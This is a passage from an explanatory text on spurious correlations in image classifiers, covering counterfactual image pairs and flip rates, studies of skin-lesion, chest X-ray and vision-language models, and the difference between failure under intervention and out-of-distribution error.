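Suppose a new background makes a classifier misread 10 animals out of 100 that it had labelled correctly, and corrects its mistakes on 10 others. Its accuracy stays the same, even though the background changed a fifth of its answers. Comparing each picture with an altered version of itself reveals all 20 changes. With two possible labels, and a cue that leaves the correct label as it was,

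change in accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled,

flip rate = share corrected + share spoiled,

where the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the prediction changes. If someone swapped grass and sand in every picture of a cow or camel, classifier A would flip on all of them and its accuracy would fall from 95% to 5%. Classifier B would flip on none.

Unlike the CounterAnimal photographs, a pair also keeps the rest of the scene the same, so both images show the same polar bear in the same pose and at the same distance. A developer can then look through the pictures whose predicted label changed. If they all show distant or half-hidden animals, the background probably matters only when the animal is unclear, as with the blurred cow.

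### Moles with and without ink

Sometimes researchers can make a counterfactual without editing an image, by changing the scene and photographing it again. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes such a test of a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 close-up pictures of skin growths. The researchers photographed each of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink from a surgical skin marker. They also cropped pictures around the mole or melanoma to remove the ink.

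| | Without ink | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign moles called melanoma | 17 of 107 | 58 of 107 | 3 of 107 |
| Melanomas detected | 22 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The false alarm rate rose from 15.9% to 54.2%, so the classifier mislabeled at least 41 benign moles that it had previously labeled correctly. Both sets showed the same moles, so differences between patients can't explain the rise.

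The AUC fell much less because it depends only on how the scores rank the pictures. Ink raised the melanoma scores, but most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. If every picture had ink, a higher threshold could remove many of the false alarms. In a clinic that marks only some moles, a threshold high enough for the marked ones could miss unmarked melanomas.

After cropping, the network raised fewer false alarms than it had before ink was applied, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps the surrounding skin had also caused false alarms, or the network was more accurate when the mole filled the picture. Comparing the pictures with and without ink therefore isolates the effect of ink better. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, which would explain why the network relied on it, but the experiment did not test this.

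### Comparing groups of faces and changing one face

Physical pairs of faces are harder to make. Researchers often measure bias in face classifiers by comparing error rates between groups of photographs, such as those of people with lighter and darker skin. This measurement is observational, and the groups may differ in other ways.

A classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a man or a woman can ignore skin colour and still have different error rates for women with different skin colours. For example, if it misclassifies 2% of women with long hair and 20% of women with short hair, its error rate is 3.8% for a group in which a tenth of the women have short hair and 11% for a group in which half do. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the classifier. But changing the skin colour in a photograph would not change the output, so a developer who tried to correct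 for skin colour would be fixing the wrong thing.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) describes an experimental alternative by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), who made synthetic faces and had human annotators identify which features the faces shared. They could then compare, for example, two faces that differed only in skin colour. If a classifier's output changes between two such faces, skin colour is the likely cause. Cohen and colleagues point out that the method takes a lot of manual work and covers only features that people think of.

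### Inferring, changing and generating again

A computer can also produce the second picture of a pair. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the unobserved particulars of this image, such as its light and camera angle.
2. Set one variable to a new value.
3. Generate the image again from the new value and the same particulars.

Suppose a picture is a single brightness value, I = 2Y + 3A + U, where Y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, A is 1 for sand and 0 for grass, and U is the light. If a picture of a cow on grass has a brightness of 2.4, U must be 0.4. Setting A to 1 and keeping U gives 2 + 3 + 0.4 = 5.4, the brightness of the same cow in the same light on sand. Drawing a new value for U would also give a cow on sand, but in different light, so it would not be the counterfactual of this picture. If several values of U could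 have produced the original, inferring U gives a probability for each, and there are several possible counterfactuals.

A counterfactual image should also change anything that depends on the changed variable. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, give the example of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so they more often have their X-ray taken lying down, from front to back (AP), than standing up, from back to front (PA). A picture of how a healthy patient's X-ray would have looked with an effusion might therefore need a different view. Changing the view does not cause an effusion, so the view is a spurious cue for effusion by the causal definition.

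Their generator, RadCF, represents each X-ray by a compressed code, z₀. During training, the researchers mix this code with random noise, z₁:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁.

A network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from the mixture, t, and the patient's age, sex, effusion status and view. The researchers follow the predicted directions from a real X-ray's code to noise. This is the first of Pearl's steps, because the noise should represent whatever the four recorded variables don't determine. The researchers then change the view and follow the directions back to a new X-ray.

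### What the checks on a generator catch

Nobody has the true second X-ray to compare with the generated one. Researchers therefore check whether the generator behaves as a correct one would:

- **Composition:** they set every variable to the value it already had, which should return the original picture. This catches damage from the generator itself, much as ImageNet-9's same-class backgrounds controlled for damage from cutting and pasting.
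- **Reversibility:** they change a variable and then change it back. This catches edits that lose details of the patient along the way.
- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers estimate each variable from the new picture. This catches edits that didn't work and edits that also changed another recorded variable.
- **Realism:** they compare the generated pictures as a set with real ones. This catches visible artefacts that could upset a classifier whatever the cue.

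A generator that always returned the original picture would score perfectly on every check except effectiveness. When Xing and colleagues used an older type of generator, a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), to change patients' apparent ages, it probably left the pictures almost unchanged. Its reversibility error was 0.000, but the apparent ages differed from the requested ones by 22.5 years on average, compared with 9.4 for RadCF.

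The same HVAE had the opposite fault when the researchers asked it to add or remove an effusion. Lower is better in the last three columns:

| Generator | Effusion changed as asked | Sex unchanged | Error in age | Reversibility error | Realism error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 14.7 years | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 years | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 5.8 years | 0.034 | 1.24 |
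| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 5.8 years | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The researchers had fine-tuned the HVAE to satisfy a set of classifiers, and it did so at the cost of changing much else about the patient. The other three generators preserved the patient better but often failed to change the effusion. (An age error of nearly 6 years is close to the best possible here, because the age classifier was off by 5.1 years even on real X-rays.)

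Effectiveness also depends on which classifier is used to measure it. With six publicly available classifiers applied to the same images, RadCF's success rate for effusion ranged from 32% to 47%. The generators ranked in nearly the same order under all six, so the comparison between generators is more reliable than any single percentage. Changing the view was much easier, and RadCF succeeded in 99.6% of images.

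### An audit of X-ray classifiers

Xing and colleagues used RadCF to test classifiers whose reliance on the view they could vary. They drew ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 X-rays from a public American collection, each with a different correlation between view and effusion. Even the least biased set had a slight correlation, with effusions in 9.9% of the AP X-rays and 17.9% of the PA X-rays. In the most biased set, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%. The researchers trained networks to detect effusion on each set, generated the opposite view of every test X-ray, and counted how often the prediction changed.

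The flip rate, or share of predictions that changed, rose from 11% with the least biased set to 47% with the most biased. The rise was nearly steady, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and flip rate. The researchers also made control images by mirroring the originals, shifting them slightly or varying their colours. The flip rate on these images stayed flat as bias increased, so the biased networks had not simply become more sensitive to any disturbance.

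On real images, the AUC of all ten classifiers stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. On counterfactual images, it fell towards 0.5, the value for guessing. A separate run with three of the bias levels, using ordinary training, gives the figures side by side. The bias level is the probability that a picture with an effusion is a PA view:

| Bias level | AUC, real images | AUC, counterfactual images | Predictions changed |
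|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.748 | 7.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.816 | 0.663 | 25.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% |

The flip rate at the highest level is well above the 47% in the main audit. It had a standard deviation of 19.7 points across five repetitions with different patients, so neither number is precise. Even at the lowest level, the classifiers' AUC fell by about 9 points on the counterfactual images, though some of that drop may be due to damage the generator did to the images.

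Xing and colleagues probably tested the most biased classifiers on real images with a weaker bias than the training set. In the most biased training set, labeling every PA image "effusion" and every AP image "no effusion" would give an AUC of about 0.96. A classifier that relied heavily on the view should score close to this on test images with the same mix of views and labels, but the measured AUC was only about 0.7. The most biased classifiers would probably have scored higher on an ordinary held-out test, which strengthens the case for changing the view directly.

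A weakness of the control images is that they never went through the generator. Regenerating each X-ray with its original view would be a better control. The comparison across bias levels partly compensates for this, because a fault that affected all ten classifiers equally could not make the flip rate rise with bias.

### Starting from the classifier

The X-ray audit needed someone to suspect the view. Cohen and colleagues start instead with a change that lowers the classifier's output, and then work out what has changed in the picture. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a code z₀ and reconstruct it from the code with a decoder D. For a classifier f, they calculate

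z_λ = z₀ − λ ∂f(D(z₀))/∂z,

which moves the code in the direction that lowers the output fastest. They increase λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again, and then decode the result. If f detects smiles, the new picture should show the same face without a smile, along with any other changes that helped to lower the output.

They then give both pictures to other classifiers, each of which detects a different attribute, and calculate the relative change:

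relative change = change in the other classifier's output / change in f's output.

A relative change of 1 means that both outputs fell by the same amount, 0 means that the other classifier's output didn't change, and −1 means that it rose by as much as f's output fell. If the smile score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and the arched-eyebrows score drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. Both images have gone through the autoencoder, so compression damage should largely cancel out.

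The researchers applied this to classifiers for 40 attributes of celebrity portraits, using 400 pictures per attribute. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the training labels and the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change between them was low. Someone who saw only the predictions might have concluded that one classifier was using the other's attribute. Pointy noses and smiling were weakly correlated, but the relative change between them was high, so a classifier can apparently connect attributes that have little correlation in its training data.

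To check the method, the researchers added 0.3 times the eyebrow classifier's output to the smile classifier's output. On an example picture, the relative change for eyebrows went from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because the biased classifier contained the eyebrow classifier. The 40 classifiers also share all their layers except the last. If a change to the nose lowers the smile score, someone still has to look at the two faces to judge whether the mouth changed too or the smile classifier itself responds to noses.

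### Animals with an extra leg

In the skin and X-ray tests, researchers changed a cue that should not have affected the answer. With vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, researchers can also change the core feature and leave the cue alone. The answer should then change, and the model fails the test if it doesn't.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) generated side views of well-known animals and used an image generator to add a leg to each. They discarded poor images by hand, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They then asked models how many legs each animal had. The core feature is the number of visible legs, and the cue is the kind of animal, since most pictures of dogs, for example, show four legs.

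Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures but averaged 2.1% on the altered animals. A model can answer "four" for a dog without counting, so the perfect score does not show that these five could count. However, a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of models' vision components with 95% accuracy. As with the JPEG traces, a network can encode something without relying on it.

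The tests also covered altered logos, flags, board games and other patterns. Across all seven kinds of picture, accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of the answers would have been correct for the usual version. If the models had only been bad at counting, their mistakes should have been more varied. Removing the backgrounds reduced the share of usual answers by 41 points but raised accuracy by 21, which means many of the changed answers were still wrong. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

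Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals, although they were nearly perfect on ordinary leg counting. Training them to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals raised their scores to 22–35%, but improved them little on other altered objects. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

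Other tests suggest that newer or larger models are not automatically more robust. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that altering the context around objects affected nearly every model tested, and that some newer models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, could be more susceptible than older ones. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models, including ones like CLIP, and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious cues more reliably than other design choices.

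### Looking for cues among a model's mistakes

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for naturally occurring spurious cues. They began with 11,225 questions about real pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model might answer that it is raining in a sunny picture because the picture contains an umbrella.

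For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue. They then tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original pictures | New pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
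| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model beat guessing on the original pictures, where the best score was 37.9%. But the researchers chose those pictures because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so GPT-4o was bound to score low, and other models may find the same pictures difficult. GPT-4o's score tripled on newly generated pictures with the same cues. The researchers attribute the general improvement to the simpler scenes in the generated pictures, but GPT-4o would also be expected to improve because the original pictures were selected from its mistakes.

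The pictures with and without a cue are not matched pairs either. The researchers generated them from separate descriptions, so two pictures of a sunny street, one with an umbrella and one without, may also show different people and buildings. With only ten pictures of each kind, chance alone could produce many 30-point gaps. If the cues had no effect and each of the three models answered half the questions correctly, about a third of the cases would still pass the filter, assuming the models' errors were independent. Since 64% passed, many of the cues probably do matter, but some of the 124 may not.

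The benchmark also defines "spurious correlation" broadly enough to include mistaking a mannequin for a person, where there may be no separate cue to remove. Still, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42% when a prompt warned it about spurious features and asked it to describe them first. Some of its errors therefore came from how it used the picture rather than from an inability to recognise what was there.

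### When the generator has learned the same correlation

A generator's training data may contain the same correlations as the classifier's. If the cows on sand in that data are mostly far away, the generator may also shrink the cow when someone asks for sand, which could make classifier B appear to rely on the background. Conversely, if the generator leaves some grass around the cow's feet, classifier A may still label the image "cow" and appear not to rely on the background.

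Both kinds of fault occur in practice. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that change a person's gender along with their hair colour, because the two are correlated in the celebrity portraits. Other methods produce faint noise that changes the classifier's output but nothing a person would notice.

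Checking the pictures by hand, as Vo's team did, removes obvious failures but is slow. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, count a flip only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also gives the new answer. This helps exclude noise that exploits the first network's exact weights, because such noise is less likely to work on another network. They tried the check on artificial pictures where the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, which matched the background's brightness in 98% of the training data. Between 0% and 36% of the edits produced a confirmed flip, depending on the method. However, the second classifier may copy the first's reliance on a spurious cue, so the check is better at excluding noise than at excluding edits that change two things at once.

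Bender and colleagues use a stricter rule. They divide a network's representation of an image into thousands of components, change one at a time, and generate the new image. They count a flip only if they can confirm that the intended component changed. They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The most active component represented trains in general, which does little to explain how the classifier tells the two apart. Ranking the components by confirmed flips instead highlighted graffiti and rail tracks, with 40 flips for the tracks. The image pairs then showed that the "tracks" component represented a central view down a receding track, so its automatic label was slightly wrong.

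The same objection applies to the X-ray audit. After RadCF changed the view, the effusion check matched the patient's original status in 73% of pictures, compared with 81% after it changed the sex and 83% after it changed the age. Some of this gap may come from the check, which uses separate effusion classifiers for the two views. If the generator did alter the effusion, it probably made the audit less sensitive. In hospitals, effusion tends to be more common in AP pictures, so the generator might remove fluid when it produces a PA picture. The biased classifiers had learned to associate PA pictures with effusion, so removing fluid would have made the flips that the researchers were counting less likely.

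The generator may also leave traces of the original view. With one version, a simple classifier could predict the original view from the inferred noise with an AUC of 0.967, although that noise should contain no information about the view.

Unrecorded variables are harder to handle because the effectiveness check can't cover them. The American X-rays had no labels for tubes and other medical devices, which are more common in some views than in others. Xing and colleagues had these labels for a Brazilian collection. There, the device check matched the original label in 67% of images after a change of view, compared with 73% to 79% after a change of effusion, sex or age. Separate classifiers for the two views may again explain part of the gap. But if changing the view also adds or removes tubes, the rising flip rate in the American audit shows reliance on either the view or something that changes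 with it, without showing which.

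## How failure under intervention differs from out-of-distribution error

A classifier can fail on unfamiliar data for many reasons, and relying on a spurious cue is only one of them. It can also rely heavily on such a cue and do well on unfamiliar data, as long as the cue still goes with the label. But failure under an intervention, such as pasting cows onto sand, can look like ordinary out-of-distribution error because the classifier rarely saw such pictures in training.

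Let D be the training distribution and D′ any other distribution of pictures and labels. A classifier's out-of-distribution error on D′ is

error on D′ = Pr(prediction ≠ Y), for a picture drawn from D′,

which is the share of those pictures that it mislabels. The definition doesn't mention a cue. It does require someone to choose D′, and a classifier has a separate out-of-distribution error for every choice.

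Failure under intervention requires someone to choose what to change in the image. In the causal model, a photograph is g(Y, A, U₃), where Y is the animal, A the background and U₃ the light, angle and camera. A classifier fails under an intervention that changes the background from a to a′ if, for many scenes, it labels g(Y, a, U₃) correctly and g(Y, a′, U₃) wrongly. Both pictures have the same animal, light, angle and camera, so only the background can explain the difference in labels.

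Failure under intervention and out-of-distribution error overlap because an intervention creates a new distribution. If coin flips decide every background, accuracy under intervention is one minus the error on the resulting pictures. This is only one of many possible distributions, and most of the others change something besides the background. Even in this case, measuring reliance on the background requires comparing the error with the error on similar pictures that keep their usual backgrounds, which is why ImageNet-9 needed a control for damage from cutting and pasting.

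### The same animals at night

Suppose a photographer takes new pictures of cows and camels at night. The flash lights the ground but barely reaches the animals. As before, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. Classifier A, which uses only the background, still scores 95%. Classifier B, which uses only the animal, drops to 70%.

| Pictures | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
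|---|---|---|
| Day, usual backgrounds (training distribution) | 95% | 95% |
| Day, backgrounds set by coin flip | 50% | 95% |
| Day, 95% of cows on sand and of camels on grass | 5% | 95% |
| Night, usual backgrounds | 95% | 70% |
| Night, backgrounds set by coin flip | 50% | 70% |

A fails whenever someone changes the backgrounds, by day or by night, while B's answers stay the same. But on the night pictures with usual backgrounds, A's out-of-distribution error is 5% and B's is 30%, so a developer who used these pictures to choose the more robust classifier would choose A. B's extra errors come from poor visibility, and training it to ignore backgrounds wouldn't help because it already ignores them.

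An experiment with coloured digits in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes a real counterpart of B, a network that saw the digits only in greyscale and so could not rely on colour. With 500 training examples, it misclassified 18% of the digits from a new distribution, compared with 31% for an ordinary network that saw the colours. With 2,000 examples, the error rates fell to 7% and 10%. Colour can't explain any of the greyscale network's errors, most of which disappeared with more data.

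### Cows on sand are already in the training data

Pictures of cows on sand make up 2.5% of the training distribution, so they are rare but not outside it. Classifier A already fails on them in that distribution, but the group is too small for this to lower its overall accuracy much. Setting the backgrounds by coin flip only makes these pictures more common.

This also limits programs that flag unfamiliar pictures. Such a program might reasonably flag a cow on the moon, but it may miss a cow on sand, which resembles pictures the classifier trained on. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors might use an algorithm mainly on elderly patients although it was trained on people of all ages. Each patient resembles someone in the training data, but the mix of patients has changed.

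### Four combinations

Real networks show all four combinations of the two faults. Three of the examples below come from experiments described earlier. The coloured-digit example comes from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compares training methods on data from changed distributions.

| Fails when the cue changes? | High error on a new distribution? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A Waterbirds network trained with every bird on its usual background. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the test included mismatched birds, but about 94% on plain grey backgrounds. |
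| Yes | Yes | A network with ordinary training on red and green digits. Accuracy was 29.9% when the link between colour and label was reversed, although guessing would give 50%. |
| Only a little | Yes | ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7% on pixelated pictures. In ImageNet-9, a ResNet-50 lost about 6 points when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. |
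| No | No | A Waterbirds network trained with no correlation between bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with all combinations in the test and about 94% on plain grey. |

The two Waterbirds networks look equally good on grey backgrounds. Making the background grey is also an intervention, so anyone who claims that a classifier fails under intervention should specify both the cue and the values it was set to.

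The ResNet-50 case is the least clear-cut of the four because it combines different networks of the same design and the 6-point loss shows some reliance on backgrounds. But pixelation caused a loss about nine times as large, and it destroyed detail without changing which backgrounds appeared with which objects.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Distributions can differ in many ways. Ye and colleagues concentrate on features that don't determine the label, and ask whether their values occur in both the training and the test data. Write p and q for the probability densities of the training and test data, and z for a value of these features. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the datasets and T the set that occur in both. Then

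diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Diversity shift adds up the probability of values that appear in only one dataset. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between values and labels differs across the two datasets, for values that appear in both. It weights each value by the square root of the product of its frequencies in the two datasets. Values that are rare in either dataset therefore count less, so a background in 50% of the training pictures and 2% of the test pictures has a weight of 0.1. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

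For cows and camels, the only feature needed is the background, and sums replace the integrals. With the usual training pictures, the formulas give:

| Test pictures | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds set by coin flip | 0 | 0.45 |
| 95% of cows on sand and of camels on grass | 0 | 0.90 |
| Half on snow, the rest as in training | 0.25 | 0 |
| All on snow | 1 | 0 |

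The shift to night photographs is also a pure diversity shift. If z describes the light and the background together, "grass at night" never occurs in training and "grass by day" never occurs in the test set, so diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) contrasts subpopulation shift, as with blond men in celebrity portraits, with domain shift, as with tissue samples from a new hospital, and treats a satellite image dataset as having both. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) apply Ye's two terms to tabular data. They describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not.

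Ye and colleagues assume that each label is equally common in both datasets, that the same rule assigns labels in both, and that every value of the core features occurs in both with the same label probabilities. Reweighting the examples can usually ensure the first assumption, but the third is hard to satisfy. For example, a cow photographed at night may have a visible outline unlike any in the training pictures, and the method would count this as diversity shift even though the outline is a core feature.

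To estimate the shifts, the researchers train a network to predict from a picture and its label which dataset the picture came from. They include the label because grass may be equally common in both datasets, in which case only its combination with the label "camel" would indicate the source. The network reduces each picture to eight numbers, and the researchers estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of these numbers. Regions where one dataset is practically absent count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are present count towards correlation shift.

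The method was tested on coloured digits by changing the correlation between colour and label. If the reported settings are the probabilities that colour matches label, the formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, somewhat low but in the right order. When the test digits were blue, a new colour, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

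The measures of diversity shift and correlation shift also trade off against each other. A network that can recognise every test picture by its novelty need not extract features whose correlation with the label has changed. The definition of correlation shift also reduces its measured size when diversity shift is large, because it counts only feature values shared by the training and test data. When diversity shift is large, an estimate of zero correlation shift is therefore poor evidence that no correlation has changed.

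### Where datasets and training methods fall

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Sites of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals supplying tissue samples | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | Link between digit and colour | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
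| NICO | Link between animals or vehicles and their surroundings | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected because a network got them wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A repeat of ImageNet's test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The Camelyon17 estimate exceeds the maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80, so it is imprecise. Ye et al. created part of the large correlation shifts in CelebA and NICO themselves. For NICO, they put 400 animals in forests and 10 on snow in one training set, then 10 in forests and 90 on snow in the test set. ImageNet-A is difficult by design but has small estimates for both shifts, which fits their warning that the size of a shift doesn't indicate its difficulty.

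They then compared 16 training methods on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. A method gained a point on each dataset where its accuracy was above the error bar of ordinary training, and lost a point where it was below. These are some of the totals:

| Method | What it encourages | Diversity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Using more than the dominant features | +2 | −1 |
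| MMD | Similar features across training sources | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Ignoring visual style | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | Low average loss | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | One best classifier for all sources | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | Equal loss across sources | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Low loss on the worst group | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift, but many of the points in the ranking came from small differences in accuracy. SagNet gained a point on PACS for scoring 81.6% against ordinary training's 81.5%, because ordinary training had an error bar of 0.0 there. GroupDRO gained its point for correlation shift by scoring 32.5% on the coloured digits, where ordinary training scored 29.9% and guessing would give 50%. For the coloured digits and the portraits, the researchers also chose each method's settings using validation pictures from the test distribution, which a developer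 facing an unknown shift would not have. The ranking gives some reason to test methods on both kinds of shift, but it is weak evidence that each kind needs its own remedy.

### ImageNet-V2, where the pictures look the same

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People can hardly tell the two sets apart, but networks are less accurate on the new one. One possible reason is correlation shift, which Ye estimates at 0.49, nearly as large as for the coloured digits.

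This doesn't establish that spurious cues cause the drop. The estimate uses whatever features best separate the two datasets, and these can include core features. If the new set contains more dogs that look like wolves, the relation between appearance and label changes even if the backgrounds stay the same. ImageNet-V2 also has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a density. Comparing two samples of the original ImageNet, each with ten images per class, would show how large an estimate sampling alone can produce.

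Accuracy may also drop on new datasets because their pictures are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses a network's class probabilities to score how confusing each picture is. It finds that the new datasets it examines contain more confusing pictures than the original test sets, and identifies this as a major source of the accuracy drops. But a spurious cue, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, can also make a picture confusing, so the two explanations are compatible.

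In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared networks' accuracy on the original test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on a version remade by other researchers. Training only on ImageNet shouldn't favor the original CIFAR-10 pictures over the new ones. Networks trained this way still lost accuracy on the new pictures, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual drop comes from training on the original distribution, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. People do about equally well on both sets.

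Swapping backgrounds between the old and new ImageNet pictures, with a control for the editing, would test the role of backgrounds more directly. If the accuracy drop then disappeared, backgrounds would be the likely cause.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Beery's paper is famous for its example of cows on beaches, but its wildlife pictures have an estimated diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0.00. The cameras stay in one place, so every site has its own background. Pictures from a new site therefore share no background with the training pictures, so there is no shared background whose correlation with the animals could have changed.

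A network can still rely on the background. If most of the coyotes in the training data come from one site, that site's bushes are a spurious cue for "coyote". At a new site, the cue has an unfamiliar value. Snow would likewise be an unfamiliar background for classifier A. If A responds to snow as it does to sand, it will label every animal a camel and score 50%, while classifier B still scores 95%. A diversity shift can therefore expose reliance on a spurious cue, so Ye's two kinds of shift don't separate spurious cues from non-spurious ones.

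*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) distinguishes the two situations using pictures of faces. After training on pictures in which everyone had black hair, a model was less confident about people with grey hair. Hair colour could not have helped the model during training because it never varied. In another test, gender and hair colour were linked in the opposite way from the training data, and the model's predictions reversed too.

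Sites also differ in lighting and camera angle, so a drop in accuracy at a new site need not come from the background. Daylight seems to be another cue. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three training sites and a fourth for testing, where the average over all test pictures hides the harm from cues such as daylight. Presumably all the sites have both day and night, so the link between daylight and the animals could change from site to site, which would be a correlation shift despite the estimate of 0.00.

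### Pneumonia at another hospital

Zech's study of chest X-rays has become a standard example of a network that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. This can work when pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, with pneumonia in 30% of those from the first and 2% of those from the second. A classifier that gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined data. Within either hospital, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The same would be true at a third hospital if it scored all the patients there alike.

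Such a classifier would do worse at a new hospital, but a drop there doesn't show that a classifier is of this kind. The new hospital might have older machines, milder cases or doctors who use the word "pneumonia" differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, tested a model trained on X-rays from Maryland on others from Spain:

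| Finding | Change in AUC | AUC in Maryland | AUC in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | +0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mass | +0.01 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | −0.07 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Infiltration | −0.13 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

When the same model was moved from the Maryland images to the Spanish ones, its AUC rose by 0.10 for pneumonia and fell by 0.13 for infiltration. If the Spanish images were simply unfamiliar, one would expect AUC to fall for every finding. The researchers point to a dispute about the labels as a possible explanation. If "infiltration" means different things in the two collections, the same labelling rule no longer applies to both, which violates one of Ye's assumptions. Some of the model's apparent errors might then be correct by the Maryland standard.

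A classifier may rely on a spurious correlation even if its accuracy rises on out-of-distribution data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. If a second hospital also takes many of its X-rays after treatment, the tubes will be correlated with the diagnosis there too, and the model may do well. It could still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

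To find the cause of a drop in performance, researchers could change one suspected cue at a time on the same X-rays, for example by covering the metal token that Zech's network had apparently used. They would also have to cover an equal area elsewhere, in case covering any part of the image disturbs the network. If covering the tokens barely changes the output at either hospital, the tokens are unlikely to explain the drop, and the researchers can look at the machines, patients and labels instead.

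### Accuracy on the line

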